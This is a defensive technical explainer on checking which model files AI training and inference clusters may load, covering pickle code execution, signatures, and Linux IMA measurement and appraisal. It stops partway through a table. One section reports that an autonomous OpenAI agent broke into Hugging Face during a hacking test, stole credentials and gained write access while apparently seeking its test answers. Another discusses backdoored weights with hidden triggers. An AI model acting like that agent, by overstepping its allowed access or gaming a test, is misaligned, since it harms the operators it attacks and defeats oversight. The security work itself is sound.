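# Deciding which model files may be loaded in AI training and inference clusters

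## What a cluster loads and how a loaded file can do harm

A machine-learning model is, in practice, a set of files. Training clusters (groups of networked machines with graphics processors or other accelerators) produce those files, and inference clusters read them to answer users' requests. Both load files all the time, whenever a model server starts, a training run recovers from a crash, or a team tries a new variant of a model. Most of these loads happen without a person watching.

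Operators have two main ways to check the files a machine loads. In measurement, the machine records a short fingerprint of each file for later review but loads the file regardless. In appraisal, the machine compares each file with a reference that someone fixed or signed beforehand, and doesn't load the file if the comparison fails. Operating systems had both mechanisms well before large language models existed. The better choice for a given model file depends on what the file is, how it reaches the machine and what the wrong file could do there.

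### Kinds of model artefact

A model artefact is any file that a cluster loads to train or run a model. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) uses 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes to represent models of one, seven and seventy billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the news site The Stack describes as the largest open-weight model to date, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take 5.6 terabytes at that precision.

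Weights rarely travel alone. For a model of seven billion parameters, a cluster might load any of the following:

| Artefact | What it holds | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers at 16-bit precision | 14 GB |
| Checkpoint for resuming training | Weights, optimiser state, step counter | About 100 GB |
| Quantised copy | The same model at lower precision, here 4 bits | About 4 GB |
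| Adapter | Extra weights that change a base model when loaded with it | Under 10 MB to several hundred MB |
| Tokeniser | The table that splits text into numbered pieces | A few MB |
| Configuration | Number and width of layers, other settings | A few KB |
| Template | The pattern that arranges a conversation into model input | A few KB |
| Custom code | Python files that define the model or prepare its input | KB |
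| Plug-in | A package that extends the server or training framework | KB to hundreds of MB |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. If a training job is to resume from it, the checkpoint also holds the optimiser's working memory. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, at four bytes each, and many training set-ups also keep a four-byte copy of the weights. Together with the two-byte weights, these take up 14 bytes per parameter, or 98 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters.

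Adapters are small because they store far fewer numbers than the weights they modify. LoRA, the best-known kind, keeps the original *d* × *d* weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices of sizes *d* × *r* and *r* × *d*, so it stores 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each.

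A file's size is a poor guide to its importance. A two-kilobyte template shapes every request a 14-gigabyte model receives, and a few kilobytes of custom code can do anything the server's own code can do. A check that covers the large weight files but skips the small files beside them misses some of the most dangerous items in the table.

### From storage to accelerator

A chat model with seven billion parameters might run on Kubernetes, a widely used system that packages programs in containers and places them on a cluster's machines. The model's files are kept in an object store, which machines reach over the network, or on a model hub such as Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets. Whoever deploys the model names it in the deployment's specification, usually as an address with a folder or version.

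Kliukovkin, who contributes code to the serving platform KServe, describes what happens there next. A helper program called the storage initialiser starts before the model server. It looks up the name, downloads whatever the remote end returns onto a temporary disk volume, and exits. The model server then starts and reads the volume. The next steps vary between servers, but generally the server reads the configuration to set up the network's layers, imports any custom code, loads the tokeniser and template, opens the weight files and copies the numbers into the accelerator's memory. Some servers can also attach adapters later, while they are running.

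The bytes can change in the store or on the network. When the model comes from object storage, the machine keeps no copy between starts, so each added replica of the server downloads the model again under the same name and could receive different bytes than the previous one did. Even after a correct download, as Kliukovkin notes, another container with access to the shared volume could modify the files after they are checked but before the server reads them. Kubernetes decides whether to accept a workload in a step called admission control, but that step happens before the storage initialiser has fetched anything.

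A training job starts from initial weights and writes a checkpoint to shared storage every few hours throughout the run. When a machine fails, the scheduler restarts the job, which looks for the most recent checkpoint. Each worker process reads its own portion, restores the weights, optimiser state and step counter, and resumes training. The cluster is therefore loading files that it wrote itself, often very recently, so nobody could have listed their fingerprints in advance. If the job resumes from an altered checkpoint, the alteration also carries over into every later checkpoint, because they all descend from the altered one.

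### Digests, manifests and signatures

The fingerprint is a digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 digest, so people can compare two 64-character strings instead of two 140-gigabyte files.

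A single digest is awkward for a model, which consists of many files. A manifest lists each file in an artefact with its digest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a single signed manifest for the whole collection, because separate signatures for each file can get out of sync and give the user more steps to get wrong. With a separate digest for each file in the manifest, a machine can compute the digests in parallel, and a user who needs only one of the file formats a hub offers for a model can check only the files in that format.

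If a digest sits in the same bucket as the model, an attacker who can replace the model can also replace the digest, and the comparison will succeed. One defense is to keep the expected digest (the reference value) somewhere the attacker cannot write, and the other is a digital signature. The signer has a secret private key and a mathematically linked public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the manifest. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest, but not to produce a new signature. The checking machine first verifies the signature, then recomputes the digests of the files on its disk and compares them with those listed in the manifest.

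The signature can then travel with the model through untrusted storage. The machine still needs a trustworthy copy of the public key, or another reliable way of tying the key to a person or organisation. A public key fetched from the same bucket as the model gives no more protection than a digest fetched from there.

### Files that run code when opened

A wrong file can do two kinds of harm. It may take over the machine that opens it, or it may be harmless to open but contain a model that behaves badly.

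Custom code and plug-ins belong to the first kind because they are programs, and loading them means running them. Weight files can also carry code, though they look like inert data and many people treat them that way. In the conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) point out that a poisoned checkpoint can run arbitrary code as it loads, while Kubernetes clusters handle weights as trusted blobs.

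The reason is often pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. The standard save function of PyTorch, a leading framework for training models, relies on it. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when it opens the file. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the format includes a way to look up a function by name and call it with arguments from the file. The file's author chooses the function. If that function starts another program, the program runs with all the permissions of the process that opened the file, before anyone has used the model's weights. Those permissions may include credentials for the model store on an inference machine, or the right to overwrite other people's checkpoints on a training machine.

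Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. Unlike pickle, safetensors has no instruction for calling a function. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, which is a table of the name, number type, shape and byte position of each tensor (an array of numbers). The numbers follow the header. To load the file, the reading software parses the table and copies the bytes. A flaw in that software could still let a malformed file do damage, as with any format, but an attacker would first have to find the flaw, whereas an attacker using pickle needs only its documented behaviour.

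PyTorch tried keeping pickle while restricting what the loader would accept. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* says the loading function's `weights_only=True` option was meant to limit loading to simple types such as dictionaries, tensors and lists. PyTorch's documentation treated loading with this option as safe, according to the advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that it was unsafe. According to the vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), dated 18 April 2025, a file could make a machine running PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier execute commands even with the option switched on. The record rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

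It is unclear whether attackers used the flaw much. Docker Scout lists an EPSS score, which estimates the chance of exploitation within thirty days, of about 0.2%. Still, a team that required `weights_only=True` had followed the official advice and was exposed until it upgraded. The protection depended on the software version on each machine, so the same file could be harmless on one node and dangerous on another. A rule about file format depends much less on which machines have been patched. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of what a deployment policy may contain.

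### Weights that behave badly

Converting a pickled model to safetensors removes any hidden code but preserves the model's behaviour, including any bad behaviour. Somebody may have trained the model to answer normally except when a certain phrase appears in the input, or to write subtly insecure code for certain users. Careless fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour with no attacker involved. In each case the file is well formed and opens safely.

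Such faults are hard to find. The file contains billions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything on its own, so a routine scan cannot rule out a hidden behaviour. Testing helps, but it can catch the behaviour only if the test includes its trigger. CoSAI adds that failures in AI systems are often subtle, that noticing them may take monitoring across many interactions, and that one compromised model can skew a large number of decisions at once. How far the damage spreads depends on what the model's outputs can affect. It may be limited for a chat assistant, but a model that writes production code or operates tools by itself may cause harm beyond the machine it runs on.

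Digests and signatures do not detect bad behaviour either. They can show that the weights on the disk are the ones somebody tested earlier, which is useful only if somebody did test them.

### How a wrong file arrives

Compromised storage is the most direct route. An attacker with write access to a bucket replaces a file and waits for the next server to start. Kliukovkin lists this route along with network interception and re-pointed model-hub revisions. A revision name such as "latest", or a branch name, is a pointer that its owner can move to a different file without altering the original file or the deployment's specification. An uploader can also trick people with a lookalike name, by registering an organisation name close to a well-known company's and copying the description of its model so that somebody picks the wrong one.

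A malicious or compromised insider could tamper with a model after training but before the publisher signs it, and the signature would then cover the tampered version. CoSAI therefore distinguishes a claim about a model at the end of training from the same claim at publication. Kliukovkin assumes for his own design that the deployment's specification is trustworthy, because an attacker who can rewrite the specification defeats every file-level mechanism.

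A compromised build job poses a threat similar to that of a malicious insider. Between training and serving, automated jobs convert formats, merge adapters into base models and produce quantised copies. These jobs need to read the original and write the result, and some also hold a signing key. An attacker who controls such a job can put an altered model in the right place at the expected time, with a valid signature if the job holds a key.

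Accidents can also do harm, and may well be the most frequent cause, though good figures are lacking. Someone deploys last month's version, a download breaks off halfway, a disk corrupts a block, or an engineer pairs an adapter with a base model it was not trained for. Some of these accidents crash the server at once, while others produce a model that runs but performs slightly worse, which can take much longer to notice.

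### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Many clusters fetch models straight from a hub, so an intruder inside the hub could in principle reach all of them at once. In July 2026 an intruder got into the largest hub, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system gained unauthorised access to part of the company's production infrastructure. The intruder entered through the pipeline that processes datasets. A malicious dataset used a loader that runs code supplied with the data, and a template in a dataset's configuration, to execute commands on a worker machine. Files that most people would class as data or settings thus acted as programs. From that machine the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

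OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, summarized in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, and Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to get the answers to its test.

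The published reports did not find altered model files. The disclosure of 16 July mentions no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and describes container images and published packages as verified clean. According to the later, more definite timeline, the agent accessed only five customer datasets, which had apparent links to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

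How reassuring this is depends on what the intruder could have done. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents obtained write permissions, even though no unauthorised package was found among those released. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent also modified a private source-code repository at Hugging Face, but nobody merged or released the change. In OpenAI's own package cache, the name of a trusted container image ended up pointing to different bytes, though there is no evidence that any workload ran them. A model's name can also end up pointing to bytes other than the ones that were trusted.

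The findings are reassuring but limited by the logs that investigators had. An operator that had recorded its models' digests before 9 July could download the models again and compare the digests to confirm whether the files had changed. Without that record, it had to rely on Hugging Face's assurance.

### Three questions for a gate

A gate is any step that determines whether a cluster may use a file. It may check whether the bytes are the expected ones, who vouched for them, and whether they are approved for this use.

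Comparing digests shows whether a file's bytes are the expected ones. It catches corruption, replacement and names that now point to a different file, provided that someone recorded the right digest beforehand and kept it out of the attacker's reach. Checking a signature establishes who vouched for the file. This is more flexible, because the operator does not need to know each digest in advance, but it is also looser. As Kliukovkin observes, anything that an accepted signer ever signed will pass, including an outdated version or a different model.

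The organisation operating a cluster has to make and record its own approval decisions. CoSAI allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as a test score, and these can inform the decisions, but the signer cannot know every cluster in which the model may end up. For example, a company might keep a version of its model without safety training for its red team, the staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. That version should not be loaded on the servers that answer customers, even though its signature is valid and its bytes are exactly as expected.

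## Measurement: recording what was loaded without blocking it

Linux can keep the kind of record that operators needed after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, computes a file's digest when a program opens the file and adds the digest to a list.

In the words of the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax*, "A measurement never blocks access to a file," though the program may have to wait while the kernel reads and hashes the contents. (IMA can also refuse files, through its separate appraisal feature.)

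### From an opened file to an entry in the list

Suppose a model server opens a 14-gigabyte weight file. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* divides what follows into three steps:

1. The kernel compares the access with the rules in its policy. A rule can refer to the file's owner, the filesystem it is on, the user opening it and whether that user wants to read or write. If no measurement rule matches, IMA records nothing.
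2. If a rule matches, the kernel hashes the file's whole contents.
3. The kernel appends an entry to its list and extends a register in the machine's TPM, a security chip with its own small memory and its own keys. IMA normally uses register 10.

Each entry holds the file's digest, the path the kernel used to reach the file, and an entry digest computed over those details. The entry digest goes into the register. The first entry after a restart summarises registers 0 to 9, where the firmware and boot loader recorded their measurements, so the list also reflects how the machine started.

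Log entries in the usual format, described in the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, show investigators the order in which files first appeared but not the time. IMA's audit feature can record the time, along with the digest, the user and the command that opened the file, in the ordinary system log, which the TPM does not protect.

By default, IMA also skips a digest it has already recorded. If a server loads the right weights, then altered weights, then the right ones again from the same path, the list has two entries rather than three. The list shows that the server has opened the altered file since it last started, but not whether it is still using that file.

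### Why an entry cannot disappear unnoticed

An intruder with full control of the machine could edit a list in ordinary memory. The register is harder to falsify, because software cannot write a value of its choice into it. Software can only ask the TPM to extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ entry digest)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register starts at zero when the machine starts. Say the server opens a tokeniser, an altered weight file and a template, with entry digests *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. The register then takes these values:

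- *R*₀ = 0
- *R*₁ = H(*R*₀ ‖ *d*₁)
- *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ *d*₂)
- *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ‖ *d*₃)

If the intruder deletes the weight file's entry, anyone who recalculates the register value from the two remaining entries gets H(*R*₁ ‖ *d*₃), which doesn't match the chip's value of H(*R*₂ ‖ *d*₃). Replacing *d*₂ with the digest of a harmless file, or swapping two entries, also changes the result. To hide the change, the intruder would have to find a different list that produces the same register value, which means breaking the hash function.

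The kernel measures a file when a program opens it, before the program reads it, so a pickled checkpoint containing hidden code is recorded before that code can run. Once it runs, the code might take control of the kernel and suppress later entries, and IMA does not detect changes to memory after a file has been opened. But the checkpoint's entry is already part of the register.

Restarting the machine erases the evidence by clearing both the list and the register. The list is only useful against a capable intruder if the machine regularly sends a copy elsewhere.

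### How a remote verifier checks the list

The copy goes to a verifier, a program on another machine. One example is Keylime, an open-source tool. Red Hat's *Enhancing security with the kernel integrity subsystem* includes a sample measurement policy for Keylime.

The verifier first sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine passes this number to its TPM and requests a quote, which is a signature over the register's value and the random number. The TPM signs with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the random number stops an intruder from reusing an old quote. The machine then returns the signed quote, an attestation of its state, along with the list.

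After checking the signature, the verifier replays the list, starting from zero and applying the formula to each entry in turn until it reaches the value in the quote. The list may contain a few entries beyond that point, because the kernel appends each entry before extending the register and may have measured another file in the meantime. The verifier ignores the extra entries for now. If it never reaches the quoted value, it cannot trust the list.

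A replay can fail without an attack. Linux can restart its kernel without restarting the hardware, and the register then keeps its old value. The replay fails if the old list did not survive the restart, or if the kernel measured a file during it.

Replaying the list takes few enough resources to do often. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, a machine might have 5,000 entries after starting and 100,000 later, at up to 300 bytes each, so the longer list would take at most about 30 megabytes. The verifier can save the last register value it confirmed and request only newer entries.

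Only the final step concerns the files themselves. The verifier compares each digest with its reference values and reports any that don't match. It can also spot an approved but outdated version, or a known file under an unexpected name. For example, the digest of the red team's model, which has no safety training, is on the company's approved list. If the list ties each digest to a path, the verifier could flag that model when it appears at the path of the customer-facing model.

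It is easy to set up the replay and omit the comparison. For the similar log that firmware produces at start-up, an older version of Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* gives "accept-all" as the default policy, under which the verifier does not try to match the log's contents. A cluster configured like this would produce valid quotes every few minutes and never report a wrong file. (Some systems go further and hand over a decryption key only if the measurements are right, which turns the record into a condition for access.)

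### Which model files the list includes

IMA has no rules unless someone chooses a policy. The usual built-in measurement policy, `tcb`, covers programs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware and any file that the root user (the administrator's account) opens for reading. It leaves out several filesystems, including tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory.

This policy suits an operating system better than a model server. A well-configured server runs as an ordinary user, and weights are not programs, so no rule in `tcb` matches when the server opens them. If the server runs as root but the weights are on a memory-backed volume, the tmpfs exclusion leaves them unmeasured. In both cases the list can look complete, with thousands of entries for system files, but contain nothing about the model.

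An operator therefore has to add a rule, and the rule cannot name a directory. IMA rules can refer to a filesystem, an owner or a security label, but not to a path. The neatest solution is to give the models a filesystem of their own and use its identifier:

`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=6f1d2c3a-8b47-4e0e-9a51-2d7c90b3e4f8`

`FILE_CHECK` applies the rule when a program opens a file, and `^MAY_READ` matches any access that includes reading. Where models share a disk with other data, replacing the last condition with `fowner=1001` would cover all files owned by user 1001. On systems with SELinux, which attaches security labels to files, a condition on the label also works. IMA stops at the first measurement rule that matches, so this rule has to come before any exclusion that would also apply.

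The rule covers small files in the same place, including templates and configuration, and helps with custom code, which is otherwise awkward to measure. The kernel recognizes a script as a program when someone runs it directly, but if someone passes it to an interpreter such as Python, the kernel detects only the interpreter starting and then reading what looks like data. *ima* (Zohar, 2024), a change to the kernel, added a way to measure scripts run through an interpreter. *ipe* (Huang), a later patch for a different kernel security module, makes explicit that the interpreter has to request a check from the kernel before running the script. A rule that matches every read in the model's filesystem works without the interpreter's cooperation.

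Any such rule misses data that never passes through a file. Some servers stream weights from object storage straight into memory, and some accept an adapter over the network while running. Kernel modules present the same problem. *Policy Syntax* warns that the rule for modules misses a module that a program passes to the kernel as a block of memory instead of a file.

Files on network storage can be a problem even when a rule matches them. Many clusters make a bucket look like a folder with FUSE, which lets an ordinary program supply a filesystem's contents. That program can return different bytes when the kernel computes the digest than when the server reads the file. The entry would then be genuine but describe something the server never loaded. According to Linux kernel documentation, rules have been able to distinguish one kind of FUSE mount from another since October 2025, so an operator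 can at least treat them differently.

IMA is better at detecting when a file may change while the server is reading it. If a download is still writing to a file when the server opens it, or another program opens the file for writing while the server has it open for reading, IMA logs a violation, with zeros in place of the entry digest. The verifier then knows that it cannot rely on the measurement to identify the bytes the server read. This would expose some cases of the attack that Kliukovkin describes, in which another container changes a model on a shared volume after a check.

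### How much happens before anyone responds

Even with a complete list and good reference values, there is a delay between loading a file and responding to it. Suppose a server loads an altered checkpoint and starts answering 20 requests per second as soon as IMA has recorded the file. The verifier polls every five minutes and recognises the wrong digest at its next poll. Staff then need 15 minutes to read the alert, confirm it and take the server out of service.

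The load can happen at any point between two polls, so the average wait for the next poll is 150 seconds and the longest is 300. The number of requests that the altered model answers is the request rate multiplied by the total delay:

- on average, 20 × (150 + 900) = 21,000 requests
- at worst, 20 × (300 + 900) = 24,000 requests

The same calculation with other settings shows where the time goes:

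| Polling interval | Time to respond | Requests, average | Requests, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 21,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 minute | 15 minutes | 18,600 | 19,200 |
| 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 3,200 | 6,200 |
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 800 | 1,400 |

Polling five times as often avoids only 2,400 requests on average, because most of the delay is the time people take to respond. Withdrawing the server automatically avoids 17,800, but it gives up much of what makes measurement attractive, since a forgotten reference value can then take a healthy server offline.

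These figures are for one server. If 50 servers restart at about the same time and download the same altered file, the average in the first row becomes 1.05 million requests. But large models take a while to copy into the accelerators after the kernel hashes the file, which shortens the window.

The same response time does less harm when a training job resumes from an altered checkpoint. If the job writes a new checkpoint every three hours and staff stop it within 20 minutes, they lose at most 20 minutes of computing, and no later checkpoint inherits the alteration. This assumes that the verifier has a reference value for a file the job wrote only hours earlier, and getting that value is the hard part.

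### Commitments to an outside verifier

With IMA, an operator checks its own machines and trusts their kernels and chips. This doesn't help an outsider who suspects the operator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has published a record-only design for this situation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) imagines that rival states have agreed to restrain AI development and that each checks what the other's data centres do.

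One of his example rules would require developers to commit to every checkpoint, during and after training, with at least one independent body. A developer commits to a file by giving that body a signed hash of it. The body learns nothing useful about the weights, but the developer cannot later present different weights as the ones it committed to.

The design also covers what the machines do with those weights. Network taps on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers hash everything that passes. Only the hashes leave the building, and the developer recomputes them to make sure that the taps reveal nothing else. The developer also keeps the underlying data (or the means to reproduce it exactly) and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which file or request. An earlier paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues,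 2026), describes the taps in more detail.

Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the developer to produce the data behind them. The data goes into a sealed computing environment inside the developer's own facility, where separate computers trusted by the developer, the verifier and a third party check it against the hashes and rerun the computation with the declared model. They release a result only if they agree. If the developer cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different output, either the developer's account was false or there was a technical fault, and an investigation follows.

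A successful rerun of the computation ties the output to the declared weights, however those weights reached the accelerator. IMA can't provide this evidence, because its list shows only that a server opened a certain file. Rerunning takes a great deal of equipment and bookkeeping, because an exact rerun needs the original software versions, type of hardware, division of work among machines and batch size at each step.

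To keep the work manageable, the verifier checks only a sample. If a fraction *p* of all workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, it finds at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a developer that cheats in 1% of its workloads, but only a 26% chance if it cheats in 0.1%. The result doesn't depend on the total number of workloads, which makes the method practical for very large data centres. The method is much weaker against a single event. If one load in a million uses a swapped checkpoint, 3,000 random checks will find it about 0.3% of the time. Cankaya relies on deterrence, since a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time. An operator worried about one bad file would do better with IMA's approach, in which the verifier checks every entry.

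Interpreting a mismatch is difficult in both systems, but more so between rivals. As Cankaya points out, a hash may fail to match because someone cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake. False alarms will wreck the agreement if the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting "malfunction" as an excuse makes cheating safer. He leaves open how to settle such disputes.

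The design remains a proposal. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account that Cankaya reviewed, includes his caution that many pieces still need extensive work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* explicitly leaves undeclared computing, including data centres that the verifier does not know about, out of its scope.

### Is a late answer good enough?

The most practical argument for recording is that a mistake in the reference values doesn't stop production. If somebody forgets to register a new tokeniser, the result is a false alarm instead of an outage. Installing the measurement policy can still cause problems, though. A malformed or empty policy file can prevent a machine from starting, and Red Hat warns that loading a policy before the kernel has the key to verify it can make the next restart hang. Both are good reasons to try a policy on one machine first.

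Recording can also start before an organisation has the list of permitted files that blocking requires. Few organisations could write down every adapter, template and plug-in that their clusters load. A few weeks of measurement would produce most of that list and probably reveal some surprises, such as a server that still uses last year's tokeniser.

The evidence also stays useful as knowledge improves. When a hub announces that one of its models contained a backdoor, an operator can search old lists for the digest and find out which machines loaded it. Cankaya makes a similar point about his commitments: verifiers can re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheat has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. Digests alone don't allow such a re-examination, because a hash cannot be turned back into a file. If the altered weights have since been overwritten, the operator knows they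 were altered but cannot study how. Keeping a copy of every unfamiliar file would solve this but would require more storage.

All of this happens after the file has been used, and how serious that objection is depends on whether the harm builds up gradually. If a chat assistant's weights are slightly degraded, 21,000 poorer answers may be tolerable, and the operator can fix the fault for later users. In a training run, a quick alert can arrive before the damage spreads to the next checkpoint.

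The delay is much harder to defend for files that run code. A malicious pickle file or plug-in can copy the server's credentials within seconds of loading. The verifier may not poll for another five minutes, and by then the intruder can be using those credentials on other machines. The entry in the list will help investigators find out how the intruder got in, but the intruder will still have the credentials after the server is taken offline.

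## Appraisal: refusing a file that fails its check

Under an IMA appraisal rule, when a program opens a file, the kernel compares the file with a reference value before the program can read it. If the comparison fails and IMA is set to enforce the result, the program gets the error "Permission denied". This stops a model server from loading an altered pickle checkpoint, so instructions hidden in the file can't run and steal the server's credentials.

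Appraisal happens entirely on one machine and, according to the IMA documentation, requires neither a TPM nor a separate verifier. This makes it simpler to operate than measurement, but it gives nobody outside the machine proof that the check took place, which is one reason to run both.

Appraisal overlaps with some familiar protections but does not replace them. Access control determines which users and programs may open a file, whatever the file contains. Encryption keeps the contents secret from anyone without the key. A malware scanner searches the contents for signs of harmful code, whereas appraisal passes any file that matches its reference value, even a harmful one.

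### A stored digest or a stored signature

Linux filesystems can attach small named pieces of data, called extended attributes, to a file. IMA looks for the file's reference value in an attribute called `security.ima`, which holds either a digest or a signature.

When the stored value is a digest, the kernel hashes the file and compares the result with it. If a program changes the file under a rule that covers writing, the kernel replaces the stored digest with a new one when the last writer closes the file. This is convenient for settings that change legitimately, but the kernel also stores a matching digest when an intruder alters a template through a program with permission to write it.

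The attribute can instead hold a signature over the file's digest, along with an identifier for the public key that checks it. If the file changes, the signature no longer matches, and the kernel cannot produce a new one because it doesn't have the private key. An IMA rule accepts either a hash or a signature unless it includes a condition such as `appraise_type=imasig`, which requires a signature.

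The choice matters most against someone with administrator rights. The Linux kernel's *ima_appraise.c*, the source code for this feature, lets a process write `security.ima` only if it has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad administrative permission. An ordinary user therefore cannot forge the attribute directly, but an administrator can alter the weights on disk, hash them and store the new digest, and the file will pass. For this reason, openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm*, a guide to these features, warns that stored digests provide no real security on their own.

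The same administrator would need the private key to forge a signature, so the key has to be kept off the model server, for instance on a separate signing server. Otherwise, anyone who took over the model server could sign any file, and every other machine that trusts the key would load it.

Even with a signature rule, an administrator can replace the current file with an older signed version. They may also be able to replace the policy, unless the kernel requires it to be signed. If they control the kernel, they can switch off the check in memory, which IMA does not aim to defend against, according to its documentation.

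### Which keys the kernel accepts

The kernel keeps the public keys for IMA signatures on a list called the `.ima` keyring. Even an administrator can add a key only if its certificate (a document that ties the key to a name) is signed by a key the kernel already trusts. Those keys may be built into the kernel or enrolled through the machine's firmware.

An organisation can set up such a chain to sign its own models. Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* describes how an administrator creates a certificate authority for IMA and uses it to sign a second key, which signs the files. The sample commands make the authority's certificate valid for ten years and the second key's certificate valid for one.

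The one-year limit may offer less protection than it appears to, because the kernel does not check the validity dates of certificates, according to the Linux kernel's *fsverity.rst*, which documents a related feature. The operator therefore has to revoke a leaked key. A second keyring, `.blacklist`, holds revoked keys and the digests of individual files, and the kernel refuses a file with a listed digest even if its signature is valid. The operator can thus block one bad model without revoking the key that signed all the others, which partly addresses Kliukovkin's point that an accepted signer's outdated files keep passing. However, somebody has to distribute the bad model's digest to every machine.

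### Protecting the attribute itself

An attacker may also change the disk while the installed system isn't running, either by removing the disk or by booting another operating system from a USB stick. The kernel's rules about who may write `security.ima` don't apply then. The Extended Verification Module (EVM), a companion to IMA, protects against this by storing a check value for the file's metadata in another attribute, `security.evm`. This metadata includes the file's owner, permissions, security labels and `security.ima`.

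The check value is either an HMAC or a signature. An HMAC is a digest that nobody can compute without a secret key, which the kernel keeps while it runs so that it can update the HMAC when a file legitimately changes. If the TPM protects the key, an attacker who edits the disk offline cannot compute a valid HMAC for a new digest in `security.ima`. However, the running kernel will compute a valid HMAC for changes that an administrator makes. A signature is made with a private key held elsewhere, so it also protects against tampering while the machine is running.

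By default, an EVM signature covers the file's inode number, which identifies the file within one filesystem, so even an identical copy would fail the check, according to openSUSE. An operator who sends one model to fifty machines needs the "portable" variant, which omits the inode number.

Neither IMA nor EVM checks a file's name. If somebody gives the red team's model the customer-facing model's name, it will still pass appraisal, though the path in a measurement list could expose the swap.

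EVM also runs only when an appraisal rule matches. A rule that selects files by owner stops applying if an attacker changes the owner, and EVM then doesn't look at the file either. Selecting by filesystem identifier avoids this problem:

`appraise func=FILE_CHECK fsuuid=6f1d2c3a-8b47-4e0e-9a51-2d7c90b3e4f8 appraise_type=imasig`

This rule requires a signature on every file in the dedicated model filesystem. It has no `mask` condition, so it applies to opening a file for writing as well as for reading.

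### Enforce, log, fix and off

What happens after a failed check depends on IMA's mode, which an administrator can set with the `ima_appraise` option when the machine starts:

- **`enforce`**, the default, refuses the file.
- **`log`** allows the file and writes the failure to the system log. Other tools call this kind of setting warn mode.
- **`fix`** allows the file and replaces a missing or wrong digest with the digest of the current contents. It does not replace signatures.
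- **`off`** performs no appraisal.

The mode applies only to files that match a rule. A machine in enforce mode with no rule for models will load any model.

Administrators use fix mode to label files at the start. In Red Hat's procedure, the administrator restarts the machine in this mode, then opens each file owned by root and reads zero bytes from it, which is enough to make the kernel hash the file and store the digest. The administrator then restarts without fix mode. The stored digest matches whatever was on the disk when the kernel hashed it, so if a template had already been altered, the altered version will pass later checks.

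An intruder with administrator rights could try to turn appraisal off by adding `ima_appraise=off` to the start-up options and restarting. When Secure Boot, a firmware feature that starts only signed boot software, is on, the Linux kernel ignores this option and keeps its default mode. Some kernels are built without the option and always enforce appraisal.

The same protection complicates a trial run, because an operator has to turn Secure Boot off to use log or fix mode. Red Hat's labelling procedure lists this as a prerequisite and ends with a reminder to turn Secure Boot back on. Running the trial on a few test machines would avoid weakening the whole cluster. The IMA documentation also suggests limiting new rules to one filesystem, so that a mistake doesn't lock the machine out of its own system files. A mistake in the rule above would stop models from loading, but the machine could still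 start.

### What happens to four files

Suppose a server opens four weight files under a rule that requires signatures. The first is unchanged since an accepted key signed it, and the second was altered after signing but still has its old signature. The third has no signature, and the fourth was signed with a key that isn't on the `.ima` keyring. For comparison, the second column shows a machine that has only a measurement rule.

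| File | Measure | Appraise, log mode | Appraise, enforce mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Loads; IMA records the digest | Loads | Loads |
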